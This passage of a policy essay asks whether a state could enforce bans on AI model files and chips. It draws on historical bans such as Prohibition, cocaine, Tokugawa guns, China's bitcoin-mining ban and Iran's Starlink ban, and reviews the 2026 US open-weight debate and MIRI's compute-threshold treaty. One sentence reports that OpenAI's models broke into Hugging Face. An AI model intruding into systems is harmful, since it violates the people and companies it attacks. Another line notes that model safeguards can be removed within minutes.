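Prices have not moved as the tax account predicts. Caulkins and Reuter judge it plausible that a cocaine seller's risk of imprisonment was more than five times higher in 2005 than in 1985, yet cocaine cost only a quarter as much after adjusting for purity and inflation. By the late 2000s, American prisons and jails held about 500,000 drug offenders, most of them involved in distribution. Cocaine use had probably declined too, but falling prices cannot explain that. Caulkins and Reuter still believe that enforcement raises prices in the long run, but they think the tax account is too simple because it leaves out how markets behave while they are growing or shrinking.

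Seizures do little to raise prices when they happen near the source, because the goods are still cheap there. Caulkins and Reuter put source-country prices at only 1–2% of retail prices in rich countries. If a crackdown made cocaine five times as expensive in Colombia and traffickers passed on the exact increase, the retail price would rise by only 4–8%. Nor do large seizures prove that supply is drying up. By United Nations estimates, the world's police and customs services seized a record amount of cocaine in 2023, about 2,300 tonnes, in a year when production also reached a record of about 3,700 tonnes. (The shares are not directly comparable, since the production figure is for pure cocaine and the seizures were of mixed purity.)

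Caulkins and Reuter think enforcement is better at preventing a mass market from forming than at shrinking an existing one, though they admit that this is hard to test. A consolidator that outlawed open-weight models now would be acting after the mass market had formed. Caulkins and Reuter also conclude that modest enforcement achieves most of what prohibition can achieve. Aziani (2026), assessing Reuter's work, credits it with showing that lighter enforcement can secure many of a ban's intended benefits.

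The supply of new advanced chips is easier to cut off than the supply of cocaine, because a trafficker can find another coca farmer within a season, but nobody can quickly replace a factory that makes advanced chips. Model files are harder to cut off than cocaine, since a person who takes over from an arrested distributor needs only one surviving copy and no farmer or smuggler.

### Did Japan give up the gun?

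Some bans have a much better reputation, and Japan's gun control is perhaps the most famous. Noel Perrin, an English professor at Dartmouth College, argued in a 1979 book that the Japanese stopped using firearms for more than 200 years after 1637 and became almost entirely gun-free. If he was right, a state without telephones or computers almost eliminated a popular weapon.

Japanese historians reject this account. Enomoto (2018), in *Giving Up the Gun*, reviews their work and traces the error through English-language writing on gun control. The first article of a 1588 edict by the ruler Toyotomi Hideyoshi ordered peasants to give up swords, bows, spears and firearms. But the second article mentioned only swords, and officials used the edict mainly to distinguish the warrior class, whose members could wear swords in public. The central government made little effort to take guns from peasants.

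Under the Tokugawa shoguns (1603 to 1867), peasants often had more guns than the warriors. In the Matsumoto domain in 1687, peasants had over 1,000 and warriors had 200. The 955 households of one mountain district had 436 hunting guns in 1745 and 586 in 1836. Samurai Archives, an online encyclopedia and so a weaker source, cites estimates of 150,000 to 200,000 firearms in the country at any one time.

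Farmers used these guns to scare or shoot the boar and deer that ate their crops. They needed permission to keep the guns, and village headmen maintained registers, though an inspection in around 1838 still found unregistered guns in about 500 villages near Edo (now Tokyo). For most of the period, people seldom turned guns on each other, even during protests. Tokugawa Japan is therefore poor evidence that a state can enforce a possession ban. It shows that a state can limit the harmful use of something while letting people keep it, provided that most of them don't want to misuse it.

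### Two confiscations

A ban in Australia took a large number of guns out of private hands. After a gunman killed 35 people at Port Arthur, Tasmania, in April 1996, the federal and state governments agreed to ban most semi-automatic rifles and shotguns and pump-action shotguns. The government bought these guns from their owners, funded by a temporary rise in an income-tax levy. Owners surrendered about 650,000 guns within roughly a year.

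The rate of compliance is uncertain because nobody knew how many banned guns there were, as several states had not required owners to register rifles and shotguns. If Australians had 800,000 banned guns, they handed in about 80% of them, but if they had 1.6 million, they handed in only about 40%. A national amnesty in 2017 brought in another 57,000 firearms of all kinds, so a large number had stayed outside the system for two decades.

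Paying Australian owners for their guns reduced how much detection the ban needed. If the state pays $700 for a rifle that its owner values at $800, an expected penalty of just over $100 is enough to make the owner give it up. The Australian public also largely supported the law after the massacre. A state could buy graphics cards in the same way, though at great expense. Buying back model files would not work, because a seller could keep a copy.

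The German occupation of the Netherlands shows what a state can do without payment or consent. In May 1943 the occupiers ordered most of the population to hand in their radio sets, mainly to stop them listening to broadcasts from London. They had a list of owners because they had required listeners to pay a licence fee since 1941. Many people obeyed, but others handed in an old or broken set and hid the good one, or built simple receivers at home. Nobody has a reliable count of the hidden sets, so any precise compliance rate would be a guess.

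The licence register identified the owners who had paid the fee, and much of the remaining enforcement came from the occupying power's penalties. A register of chip buyers would give a consolidator a similar start, but it would not show who still had a chip after claiming to have sold or broken it.

| Banned good | Share thought to comply | Link of the enforcement chain that broke or held |
|---|---|---|
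| Alcohol, United States, 1920–1933 | No count of people; drinking fell to about 30% of its former level, then recovered to 60–70% | Detection was patchy; punishment broke in the courts, and many states did not keep up enforcement |
| Cocaine and heroin, United States, since 1980 | Unknown; the number of users probably fell, but so did prices | Punishment held; new sellers replaced those in prison |
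| Peasants' firearms, Tokugawa Japan | No general ban to comply with | Registration held in part; limits on use held for most of the period |
| Semi-automatic and pump-action guns, Australia, 1996–1997 | Uncertain; 40% to 80% for a stock of 1.6 million to 800,000 | Surrender held, helped by payment; detection of unregistered guns was weak |
| Radio sets, occupied Netherlands, 1943 | Uncertain; large numbers surrendered, an unknown number hidden | Identification held through the licence register; detection of hidden sets broke |

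### Could cheap surveillance have repaired the broken links?

Supporters of AI surveillance have a good answer to some of this history, because a state can also watch for bribery. Software could compare agents' bank deposits with their salaries, search their messages for contact with sellers, and flag officers whose raids always come after the stock has gone. It could also link small sales to the same supplier, so that prosecutors could charge a repeat seller as one instead of treating each case as a first offence.

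The record of Prohibition supports part of this answer. The commission called bribery extremely difficult to discover and prove, and it found that agents caught small offenders more easily than the organizers behind them. General Andrews testified in 1926 that the main source of illegal liquor was industrial alcohol diverted from lawful uses. Firms handling this alcohol needed government permits, and AI reduces the work needed to compare their purchases with their real output. The commission also thought that completely effective enforcement would require the government to monitor motor vehicles systematically, which number-plate cameras now make possible.

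But the government could have watched its own staff without AI. The prohibition service had 4,386 employees in 1930, so one auditor for every fifty employees would have required fewer than 90 auditors. A bigger difficulty was that corruption extended to police, prosecutors and politicians, some of whom had local investigations suspended or stopped. AI alerts about bribed agents would help honest leaders control their subordinates, but would be of little use if they went to officials who shared the bribes.

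Surveillance would have done even less to stop juries from acquitting defendants, judges from suspending fines and legislatures from repealing their own laws. They were using their constitutional powers, usually in the open. Someone consolidating power could remove those powers by abolishing jury trials or taking over local police. The ban might then hold, but political control would account for much of the success that Patel's argument attributes to cheap surveillance. Separately, a state that caught every drug seller within a month would still face new ones as long as drug prices made a month of selling worth the risk.

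Bribery under an AI ban would also depend on how much money people could make by breaking it. The commission traced the corruption of the 1920s to the profits of the liquor trade, which made far more money available for bribes than the government could match in salaries. An illegal trade in model files might earn very little, since any buyer could give copies away. But a single data-center chip already sells for tens of thousands of dollars, and a ban would push the price higher. Customs officers and warehouse guards would therefore be the people most worth bribing, and the ones a consolidator would have most reason to watch.

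## The view that a ban need only reach companies, hosts and large clusters

A consolidator might tolerate a hobbyist who keeps a banned model on a spare drive. One copy of a model has little effect until somebody runs it on a lot of hardware, offers it to the public or builds a business on it, and a state can stop most of that by regulating companies.

If regulating companies is enough, AI surveillance matters much less than its supporters think. By the invented figures in the first section, policing one person with human staff costs $130 a year, including investigations and sanctions. If policing a company costs a hundred times as much, policing 20,000 companies would cost $260 million a year, which a large state could afford without AI.

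Companies are also easier to deter. They keep accounts, own assets that a court can seize, and have employees who might report them. A $10,000 fine would not deter the small firm in the first section, but a regulator could instead set the fine as a share of revenue or close the firm.

### The American debate over open-weight models

The United States considered measures of this kind in 2026. On July 16, the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI announced its Kimi K3 model and promised to publish the weights by July 27. According to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*, it was the first Chinese model to top a major coding leaderboard ahead of the leading American models.

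Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, accused Moonshot of covert large-scale distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. As Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, recounts, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then said that sanctions and Entity List designations would be on the table. (The Entity List names foreign organizations that American firms need a licence to supply.)

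Officials had been considering options since 2025. The Decoder's *Trump administration reportedly builds a slow-motion ban on Chinese AI models* summarizes Axios reporting that they had considered putting Chinese AI labs on a sanctions list, issuing security warnings, and making American companies liable for hosting Chinese models. None of these measures would require searching private computers. Dean Ball, a strategist at OpenAI, predicted that vague warnings could be enough, because they create so much regulatory risk that "every regulated enterprise backs off". The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions* cites a New York Times report that the White House preferred bans on specific models to a blanket ban.

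The industry replied on July 24 with an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). It concedes that developers can't control weights once they are released and that modified versions are hard to trace, but it opposes prohibition. The signatories argue that defenders against cyberattacks need models as capable as the attackers' and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. Uren gives the example of Hugging Face, a model-hosting company that OpenAI's models broke into in July. The safety guardrails of frontier models stopped the company from using them to analyze the attack, so it ran GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own hardware and worked through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours.

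Lawfare counts more than 230 companies and organizations that signed the letter. They include Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Hugging Face, which host models or rent out the hardware to run them, and the chip designers Nvidia and AMD. A state would depend on these companies to carry out a ban on hosting. Their opposition is a political obstacle to a ban, but it doesn't mean they would break the law once it passed.

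Anthropic did not sign, but its chief executive also rejected a ban. In *Our position on open-weights models*, Amodei (2026) wrote that protectionist bans would not address his most serious security concerns. He wants mandatory safety tests for all powerful models, open or closed, and stricter controls on chips.

The government has so far not restricted the model files themselves. On August 4 the White House told AI companies that open-weight models would be exempt from its new voluntary safety tests, according to The Straits Times (*China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*). By mid-October no Chinese open-weight developer was on the Entity List over distillation, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026), which describes a mix of procurement bans and technical defences instead. The government had not published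 its testing framework either, and according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), it remained unclear which models the framework covered.

In November the US Commerce Department issued an interim rule that restricts sales of AI chips to third-party data centers in countries under an arms embargo and requires licences for five more countries (Johnson, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, November 16, 2026). The rule is meant to stop Chinese developers from training models on American chips that they reach over the internet, according to the Associated Press (*Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access*, 2026).

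### Can a government reach the hosts?

*US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026), published in August, is the fullest defence of a ban enforced through hosts. MacCarthy thinks banning open models in general would be a terrible idea, but he wants to outlaw those that fail a safety assessment. He was answering the objection that published weights spread around the world within minutes, so a ban would stop only law-abiding users.

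MacCarthy points out that people say the same about gun laws, and that governments ban guns anyway and make the public safer. They also outlaw copyright infringement, though some people still infringe. Anyone who wanted a banned model would have to download it from a platform such as Hugging Face or run it on servers rented from a company such as Amazon, and American law applies to both. The model would still be available illegally, but ordinary companies would not want to get it that way.

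Guns are a better comparison for chips than for model files, which are closer to copyrighted films. Studios have never eliminated pirated copies, but they have kept them out of cinemas and off the major streaming services, where most of the money is. MacCarthy's claim that criminals might struggle to get the weights is less convincing. It could be true of a model that fails its assessment before release, but people have downloaded Alibaba's Qwen models more than a billion times, as the National Law Review notes, and a takedown order to Hugging Face would not remove any of those copies.

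When a single company holds a model's weights, a government can interrupt access for every user by regulating that company. On June 12 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export two new models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to any foreign person, even one inside the United States. Anthropic could not check each user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all its customers worldwide (Khawam 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). Fable 5 came back on July 1 with additional safeguards. Khawam argues that export controls can still work after developers lose control of published weights, but only at the right chokepoints.

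The legal basis for such orders is uncertain. An article in Lawfare doubted that using a model remotely counts as an "export" under existing rules, and noted that the House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access. Published weights have had stronger protection. A LessWrong post also called *The Open-Weight Paradox* notes that an American export rule covering the weights of very large models exempted any model its developer had published. A consolidator could change these laws, but it would still have to decide what a ban should look like. In November, *Where the Weight Lies* (Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers, 2026) asked that question, and whether anyone could implement a ban.

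Foreign hosts are a larger problem. MacCarthy himself says the enforcement problem lies in offshore facilities, which American law cannot easily reach, and he proposes cooperating with China to address it. The Associated Press gives the example of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that provides Chinese firms with computing power from data centers in Southeast Asia. It is suspected of diverting advanced Nvidia chips to China.

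### Why govern computing power?

A state that cannot control the files can try to control the hardware. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, summarizes the usual rationale in three properties of computing power, or "compute":

- It is detectable, because training a large model takes physical infrastructure that uses a great deal of electricity.
- It is excludable, because export controls and licences can keep advanced chips from a buyer.
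- It is quantifiable, because a regulator can count the floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps of a computation, and use the total as a rough measure of a model's capability.

Once model files are public, they have none of these advantages, and even a file's size is a poor guide to what the model can do.

The European Union's AI Act already uses such a measure, putting extra duties on developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. But the EU, the United States and Britain have relied on developers to report their own figures, and Ansari finds that none of the three has an independent technical way to check them.

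A state could most easily start with cloud companies, which already keep billing records of which chips each customer used and for how long. Ansari rates monitoring based on these records as deployable today, but the records don't cover chips a company keeps on its own premises. A customer can also split a large job among several providers so that none of them sees all of it.

The argument for governing compute is strongest for training. An open-weight model has already been trained, and running it takes far less hardware than training it. Chip controls therefore affect how many copies of a published model people can run, and how fast, more than whether they can run it at all.

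### The MIRI draft agreement

The most detailed plan of this kind comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that regards advanced AI as a threat to human survival. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. The treaty aims to stop anyone from building superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks), for decades if necessary.

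The draft bans possessing more than 16 H100-equivalents of hardware (the computing capacity of 16 Nvidia H100 chips), or more than 1,280 gigabytes of chip memory, outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Two standard servers with eight H100s each would be legal in a private building, but adding a third would not. To stop people from dividing a large cluster into legal pieces, the draft also counts chips as one cluster if they share a fast enough connection or work on the same task.

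New training runs above 10^24 FLOP are illegal, and runs between 10^22 and 10^24 need approval and monitoring. Smaller runs need no permission. The ban on further training of an existing model starts at 10^23 FLOP.

The duties fall on states, which must each prevent the development of superintelligence within their borders and help, or at least not obstruct, reasonable efforts to prevent it elsewhere. They must locate the AI chips on their territory, bring large clusters under monitoring and track new chips from the factory. At first, inspectors would need continuing physical access. States that do not join the coalition are not allowed to own chips that could lead to superintelligence if unsupervised. The coalition would pressure violators with sanctions and could go as far as disrupting their AI projects.

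Scher and colleagues want people to keep the AI they already have. They chose to target training partly because controls on inference would be more invasive, but they warn that such controls would become necessary once someone had trained a model that was dangerous to run. By that reasoning, a consolidator that regards today's open-weight models as dangerous already needs controls on inference.

### What fits below the threshold

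A private owner could run large models on 16 H100s. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model from January 2025, has 671 billion parameters, which take up a little over half of the permitted memory at one byte each. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B fits on a single H100. According to estimates in the draft, training took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek-R1 and 5 × 10^24 for gpt-oss-120B. Under the agreement, nobody could train either model again, but anybody could run them on legal hardware.

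DeepSeek-R1 uses about 37 billion of its parameters for each token, and each of those parameters takes roughly two operations. At a tenth of their peak speed, the 16 chips would produce about 21,000 tokens a second. That is enough to run some 400 conversations or AI agents at once, around the clock, at 50 tokens a second each. It would serve a medium-sized company, or a criminal group with much bigger plans than a hobbyist's.

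The hardware limit does more to slow training. An H100 performs up to 989 trillion operations a second, and the table assumes that the cluster averages half of that:

| Training run | Status under the draft | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | Monitoring begins | 15 days |
| 10^23 FLOP | Ban on further training of existing models begins | 5 months |
| 10^24 FLOP | Ban on new training begins | 4 years |

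A developer would probably give up on a training run that took four years, as Scher and colleagues intend. But no limit on clusters would prevent people from removing an existing model's safeguards, which takes much less time. *The Open-Weight Paradox*, the paper on AI access in poorer countries, cites a UK AI Security Institute finding that a few dozen training examples can do this within minutes.

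Uren cites another report by the institute, which put the leading open-weight models of April 2026 only four to seven months behind the frontier.

### A threshold that has to keep falling

Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to train a model of a given ability falls by a factor of three each year, as researchers find better methods. To keep that ability out of private hands, the limit on clusters would have to fall just as fast. It would go from 16 H100-equivalents to about five after one year, fewer than two after two, and 0.2 after four, which is roughly the speed of one top gaming card.

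Progress can also come in jumps. According to the same line of research, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2 on its own. Another improvement of that size would lower the limit to about two chips, possibly with little warning.

Scher and colleagues accept that ordinary computers would eventually become dangerous as training requires less computing power. They doubt that anyone could monitor all of those computers, and they think it would be wrong to try, so they propose banning research that makes training more efficient. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to it. That is far fewer people to watch than everyone with a graphics card. They would check compliance through interviews, intelligence gathering and whistleblowers. But researchers can work out a new method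 on paper and test it on a small machine, and one published result would help every private owner of a computer.

Some consolidators could leave the limit unchanged. If a government's own models keep improving, a rival with 16 chips may fall further behind even as the rival's models get better. But that lead would not reassure a government worried about models reaching a fixed level of capability, such as being able to help someone make a virus.

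### What a consolidator would gain

How well this kind of ban works depends on what the consolidator wants. If it wants to control the market, a rule on hosts could achieve most of that. According to the National Law Review, Chinese models accounted for about 61% of the tokens in mid-2026 on OpenRouter, a platform that passes developers' requests to many models. A government could order OpenRouter to drop the banned ones. The figure covers only one platform, but it shows how much use passes through companies that a government can identify and penalize.

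A consolidator that fears a rival power could also get much of what it wants if it finds the large clusters. At the rate estimated above, an organization that needs a million AI agents would need about 2,500 16-chip clusters, costing roughly $1.25 billion. Someone would have to buy, house and power those 40,000 chips without attracting attention.

The same ban is weak at preventing misuse. Amodei objected that restricting American companies' use of Chinese models would not address the danger "because bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses", as quoted in The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Amodei doubles down on open-weight risk stance*. He also thinks biological threats strongly favour the attacker, since a capable model could help someone weaponize a virus quickly but defences would take years to build. Closing the hosts would help somewhat by making the model harder for newcomers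 to find, but it would not affect a determined person who already has a copy.

### Where the activity goes

Critics add that a ban on visible use would push some of it out of sight. *The Open-Weight Paradox* argues that when states restrict access without offering a supervised alternative, users move to informal channels, offshore providers and smuggled hardware, where nobody can audit them. Ball similarly warned that if regulators frightened the largest cloud companies away from Chinese models, startups would turn to "sketchier providers".

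The paper's evidence for this shift is mixed. Its best example is a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025, in breach of American export controls. At the prices in the MIRI draft, that sum would buy around 5,000 H100s, enough for more than 300 clusters at the legal limit. The case shows that people will buy restricted chips, but the authorities did catch this network.

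The paper also mentions programs such as Ollama and LM Studio, which let people run compressed models on home computers. They show that moving to private hardware is easy, but no ban drove people to adopt them. The consulting firm Gartner surveyed 302 cybersecurity leaders and found that 69% of organizations suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited public AI tools. The survey is weak evidence of a move to hidden hardware because those employees were breaking company rules to use public services, many of which a ban on hosts could shut down.

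Better evidence came from the three weeks when Fable 5 was unavailable. According to an article in Lawfare, the episode damaged users' trust around the world, and even Palantir, an American defence contractor, publicly advised customers to seek independence through open-weight models. Nobody has measured how many customers followed that advice. But the episode gives a plausible reason for displacement, since a company that has lost a hosted model overnight has good reason to keep the next one on its own machines.

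A consolidator would also lose information from such a move. While a customer rents chips from a cloud company, the billing records show how much computing power they use. Those records stop if a ban on hosting leads the customer to buy 16 chips and put them in a back room.

A supervised alternative could keep many users where the state can monitor them. *The Open-Weight Paradox* suggests monitored cloud services with subsidized access, and a consolidator with the best models could offer them cheaply. Most companies would probably accept, since they want working software and little trouble with regulators. Those who refused would include both the people with the most to hide and people who just didn't want the government reading their prompts, and the state couldn't easily tell them apart.

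## How bans have fared under states that monitor heavily

China's 2021 ban on bitcoin mining is the closest test so far of whether a state that monitors heavily can get rid of computing hardware it doesn't want. The Chinese state owns nearly all of the electricity grid and the three big internet providers, and it was already filtering the country's internet traffic. Miners had to shut down, leave the country or hide, as owners of AI chips would under a possession ban.

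Bitcoin miners around the world use computers to guess a number that fits the next block of transactions, and the first to find one receives new bitcoin. Hashrate is the number of guesses the machines make per second, usually given in exahashes per second (EH/s). One exahash is a billion billion guesses. A miner needs a steady internet connection and specialised machines called rigs, each of which draws about 3 kilowatts day and night.

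China's ban covered cryptocurrency mining but did not make it an offence to own a rig. Chinese companies went on making most of the world's rigs. China therefore tried to stop people from running hardware, which should be easier than stopping them from storing it unused.

### Mining in China since 2019

Two organizations publish the main estimates. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance covers the period up to January 2022, in Rauchs (2021), *Geographic shift*, and in its *Bitcoin mining* (2022). Later figures come from Hashrate Index, the data service of the mining company Luxor. Its *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (2025) has the 14% figure that Reuters reported in November 2025, and Philpot (2026), also titled *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update*, gives the newest figure.

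| Date | China's share of world hashrate | China's hashrate |
|---|---|---|
| September 2019 | 75.5% | not given |
| Just before the ban, 2021 | about 38% | roughly 70 EH/s |
| July–August 2021 | reported as zero | reported as zero |
| September 2021 | 22.3% | 30 EH/s |
| January 2022 | 21.1% | 40 EH/s |
| October 2025 | 14.1% | 145 EH/s |
| Mid-2026 | 12.2% | 115 EH/s |

(The hashrates for early 2021 and January 2022 are calculations from Cambridge's shares and world totals.)

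China's share of mining had already halved before the ban, so the ban caused at most part of the fall from 75%. After January 2022, China's hashrate more than tripled, but its share kept falling because mining grew even faster elsewhere.

### How researchers locate miners

The best evidence that the ban worked at first is that the world's total hashrate fell by 38% in June 2021, which Rauchs notes was roughly China's share before the crackdown. Anyone can estimate this total from the public record of how fast miners complete blocks, and it includes miners who operate in secret.

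Finding out which country the machines are in is much harder. Most miners join a pool, a service that combines their guesses and divides the winnings, and the pool can see each miner's internet (IP) address. According to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Methodology*, a handful of pools with about a third of the world's hashrate sort these addresses by country and send the centre the totals. The centre assumes that the rest of the hashrate is divided among countries in the same proportions.

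A miner can defeat this method by using a proxy server or virtual private network (VPN) to route traffic through a machine elsewhere. Cambridge's map showed a lot of mining in Ireland and Germany, where the researchers knew of hardly any. On the map, the two countries together had 9.2% of the world total in August 2021, when China supposedly had none, and 5.0% the following January.

The rebound in September 2021 is suspicious because nobody could have found hidden sites for 30 EH/s of machines in a month. Cambridge's researchers think it more likely that many Chinese miners kept working through the summer behind foreign proxies, then switched to Chinese ones when they felt safe enough. Distant proxies reduce miners' income, since a winning guess that arrives late may earn nothing. If the researchers are right, mining in China never stopped, and the figure of zero was wrong.

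Hashrate Index uses a different method, which combines data from mining pools, rig sales and the software that miners install on their rigs (*Top 10 Bitcoin Mining Countries of 2026*, 2026). This should be harder to fool, because a proxy doesn't disguise a sale, but somebody still has to choose how much weight to give each kind of data. Some of the apparent fall from 21% to 14% could come from the change of method.

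Reuters also found a sign of recovery that doesn't depend on IP addresses. Canaan, a large maker of mining rigs, earned 30.3% of its revenue in China in 2024, up from 2.8% in 2022. Some of the rigs it sold there may have since left the country.

### How officials looked for miners

Chinese officials had better data than the researchers. They knew the addresses of the large mining pools, and the state internet providers could look up which customers connected to those pools. Miners in chat groups described providers phoning people about suspected mining and then sending staff to inspect, according to The Block's *China’s escalated crypto mining crackdown sparks a new round* (2021). The power companies also searched for abnormal electricity use.

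These methods could find very small operations. In October 2021, Jiangsu province announced it had found about 4,500 addresses linked to mining, which together used 260,000 kilowatt-hours a day. That is an average of 2.4 kilowatts per address, about as much as an electric kettle draws. About a fifth of the addresses belonged to public institutions, according to Fortune's *Hundreds of banned crypto miners were using electricity at China’s state firms* (2021). According to The Block's *China's Zhejiang busts GPU miners earning crypto in government agencies* (2021), investigators in neighbouring Zhejiang screened nearly 4,700 addresses and traced 184 of them to 77 public bodies, and nearly 50 people were punished.

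But the 4,500 addresses that Jiangsu found drew only about 11 megawatts in total, or 0.01% of the province's electricity demand. In December 2021 a miner in Sichuan, whom CNBC called Ben, described two hidden sites of 12 and 8 megawatts in an interview that NBC Washington carried. Those two sites together used nearly twice as much power as all the addresses found in Jiangsu.

Ben ran most of his rigs on hydropower taken directly from small dams, so their consumption never appeared on the main grid. He placed another thousand rigs around the country, where friends had spare industrial power. A foreign pool helped him set up a server that made a site with thousands of machines look as if it had five. Others put a few rigs in each of many rural houses, as a miner named Lee told Forkast, or bought power from factories that already used a lot.

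By Ben's account, China Telecom still noticed suspicious activity and told the central government, which passed the tip down to the province and then the town. The local government telephoned the power plant, whose owner liked Ben and covered for him. Ben switched off for a few days, disguised his traffic better and started again. Detection had worked, but confirmation failed. More accurate detection would not have helped, because the official who had to check the alert would still have relied on the plant's owner, whom Ben was paying.

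### Why mining came back

Cryptocurrency mining has revived in China despite the ban mainly because some electricity there is very cheap. Sichuan's dams produce more than the province can use in the rainy season, and Xinjiang, in the far west, generates power that the grid can't carry to the cities. Miners can make money from this surplus by running rigs near where the power is generated. TheEnergyMag's *Miner Weekly* (2025) reported, citing several people in the rig trade, that mining had revived in Xinjiang, although no public data break down China's hashrate by region.

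Becker's model helps to explain why the risk of being caught deterred so few people. Suppose the only penalty is losing the rig, and that electricity costs 4 cents per kilowatt-hour. Speeds below are in terahashes per second (TH/s), or trillions of guesses. Mining income in 2026 follows Philpot's figures, and the other inputs are rough assumptions:

| | Late 2021 | Mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of a good rig | 100 TH/s | 200 TH/s |
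| Income per day | $24 | $6.40 |
| Electricity per day | $2.90 | $3.40 |
| Profit per year | $7,700 | $1,100 |
| Price of the rig | $9,000 | $3,000 |
| Yearly chance of seizure needed to deter | 86% | 37% |

In late 2021, it made financial sense for a miner with cheap power to continue unless the police were almost certain to find the rig within the year. By mid-2026, the bitcoin price had halved from its peak and mining income was close to a record low, so a much smaller risk of being caught was enough to justify stopping. A miner who paid 8 cents per kilowatt-hour for electricity would have been losing money and would have stopped even if the police had not been looking.

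Bitcoin mining also gave Chinese savers an asset they could sell for dollars anywhere. Such assets are hard to get in China because the government restricts how much money people can move abroad.

Local officials often gained from mining too. Xiao Yi, the Communist Party chief of Fuzhou in Jiangxi province, protected a company that ran 160,000 rigs between 2017 and 2020 and used a tenth of the city's electricity. The mining predated the national ban but took place during an earlier crackdown. According to Silicon UK's *China Ex-Official Publicly Shamed Over Crypto Corruption*, the company posed as a big data and cloud computing business, and Xiao had departments fabricate statistics to cover its power use. Caixin Global's *Ex-Provincial Official Gets Life for Bribery and Aiding Crypto Mining* (2023) reported that a court sentenced him to life in prison that year for taking more than 125 million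 yuan ($17.4 million) in bribes and for abuse of power, which included helping the miners. Power use on that scale could be noticed without AI, but the officials who could see it had orders to hide it.

Finally, many miners doubted that Beijing was serious. The government had cracked down on cryptocurrencies several times before and then relaxed, so small operators assumed that they could lie low for a few weeks. In February 2026 eight agencies replaced the 2021 notice on cryptocurrencies with a new one that still requires officials to find and close existing mines and forbids new ones (廖 and 夏 2026, *中国境内虚拟货币监管新规 42 号文的解读与思考*, a law firm's commentary). This suggests that some mines are still operating.

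### Did the ban work?

If China had kept its 38% share of the world's hashrate, it would have had about 390 EH/s in October 2025 instead of 145. By that measure, the ban removed more than 60% of the mining China would otherwise have had. This is a rough guess, because China's share was already falling and the rigs that left added to other countries' hashrate.

But 145 EH/s is also about twice what China had just before the ban. Newer rigs make more guesses with the same electricity, so this doesn't mean twice as many machines. If the rigs running in mid-2026 needed 20 joules per trillion guesses, China's 115 EH/s would draw about 2.3 gigawatts, the output of two large nuclear reactors. That is a lot of illegal hardware, but it would use only about 0.2% of China's electricity.

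The latest figures suggest that enforcement still has an effect. China's hashrate fell by 21% between October 2025 and mid-2026, while the world's fell by about 9%. Philpot attributes most of the worldwide decline to low mining income but says enforcement in Xinjiang continues to reduce underground mining in China. If China's hashrate had fallen at the world's rate, it would have been about 132 EH/s, so enforcement and other local causes may account for a little over half of the fall.

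This was largely a success if the aim was to free up electricity and drive large mining companies abroad. But a consolidator trying to stop anyone from running a dangerous model could not tolerate gigawatts of hidden computers.

### Satellite terminals in Iran

Starlink, a satellite internet service run by the American company SpaceX, lets people in Iran bypass the national network, which the government filters and sometimes shuts down. In June 2025, shortly after the war with Israel, parliament passed a law that made it an offence to own an unlicensed terminal, as well as to use, buy or sell one. The law became final in October. Personal use carries six months to two years in prison. Importers and dealers face longer terms, and a court that finds an intent to spy can impose the death penalty.

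A satellite internet terminal is easier to find than a model file. Its dish needs a clear view of the sky, so it usually sits on a roof or balcony where neighbours or a drone can see it, and it emits radio signals that nearby equipment can detect. In January 2026, when the government cut off almost all internet access during nationwide protests, users and monitoring groups reported searches for dishes and heavy jamming. Jamming degrades the service for everyone in range, so the state doesn't have to identify the owners.

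Press reports that month commonly put the number of terminals at about 50,000, or one for every 1,800 people. A year earlier, an Iranian trade body had estimated that there were more than 30,000 users. Both figures are uncertain estimates, because owners have good reason to keep quiet and some of the estimates came from activists who help supply the terminals. SpaceX must know how many are active but has not published a figure. The estimates suggest that ownership grew as the penalties got harsher, though the ban may still have kept it far below what it would otherwise have been.

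Iran's ban on satellite television is older and has fared worse. Parliament outlawed the dishes in the 1990s, and police have raided rooftops ever since. In July 2016, the news agency AFP reported, a militia destroyed 100,000 dishes and receivers at a ceremony in Tehran. At about the same time, the culture minister, Ali Jannati, said that some 70% of Iranians were breaking the law by owning a dish. Police could see the dishes from the street, and owners risked a fine of up to about $2,800, but there were far too many owners to punish, and officials like Jannati thought the law needed to change.

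The Starlink ban looks stricter partly because few people have terminals. They cost more than a television dish, and someone has to pay the subscription from abroad. If terminals became as cheap and common as dishes, the government might have the same trouble enforcing the ban.

### Foreign media in North Korea

North Korea punishes possession more severely than either of these states. A law from December 2020 sets a penalty of 5 to 15 years of forced labour for watching or keeping South Korean films, dramas or music, and allows execution for importing or distributing them. In September 2025 the United Nations human rights office reported that the state had carried out such executions and that new technology had helped make surveillance more pervasive over the previous decade.

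People still do much of the detection. Special squads search homes without a warrant, neighbourhood leaders report on residents, and officers stop young people in the street to look through their phones. When DVDs were common, squads cut the power to an apartment block before a raid so that residents couldn't eject the discs.

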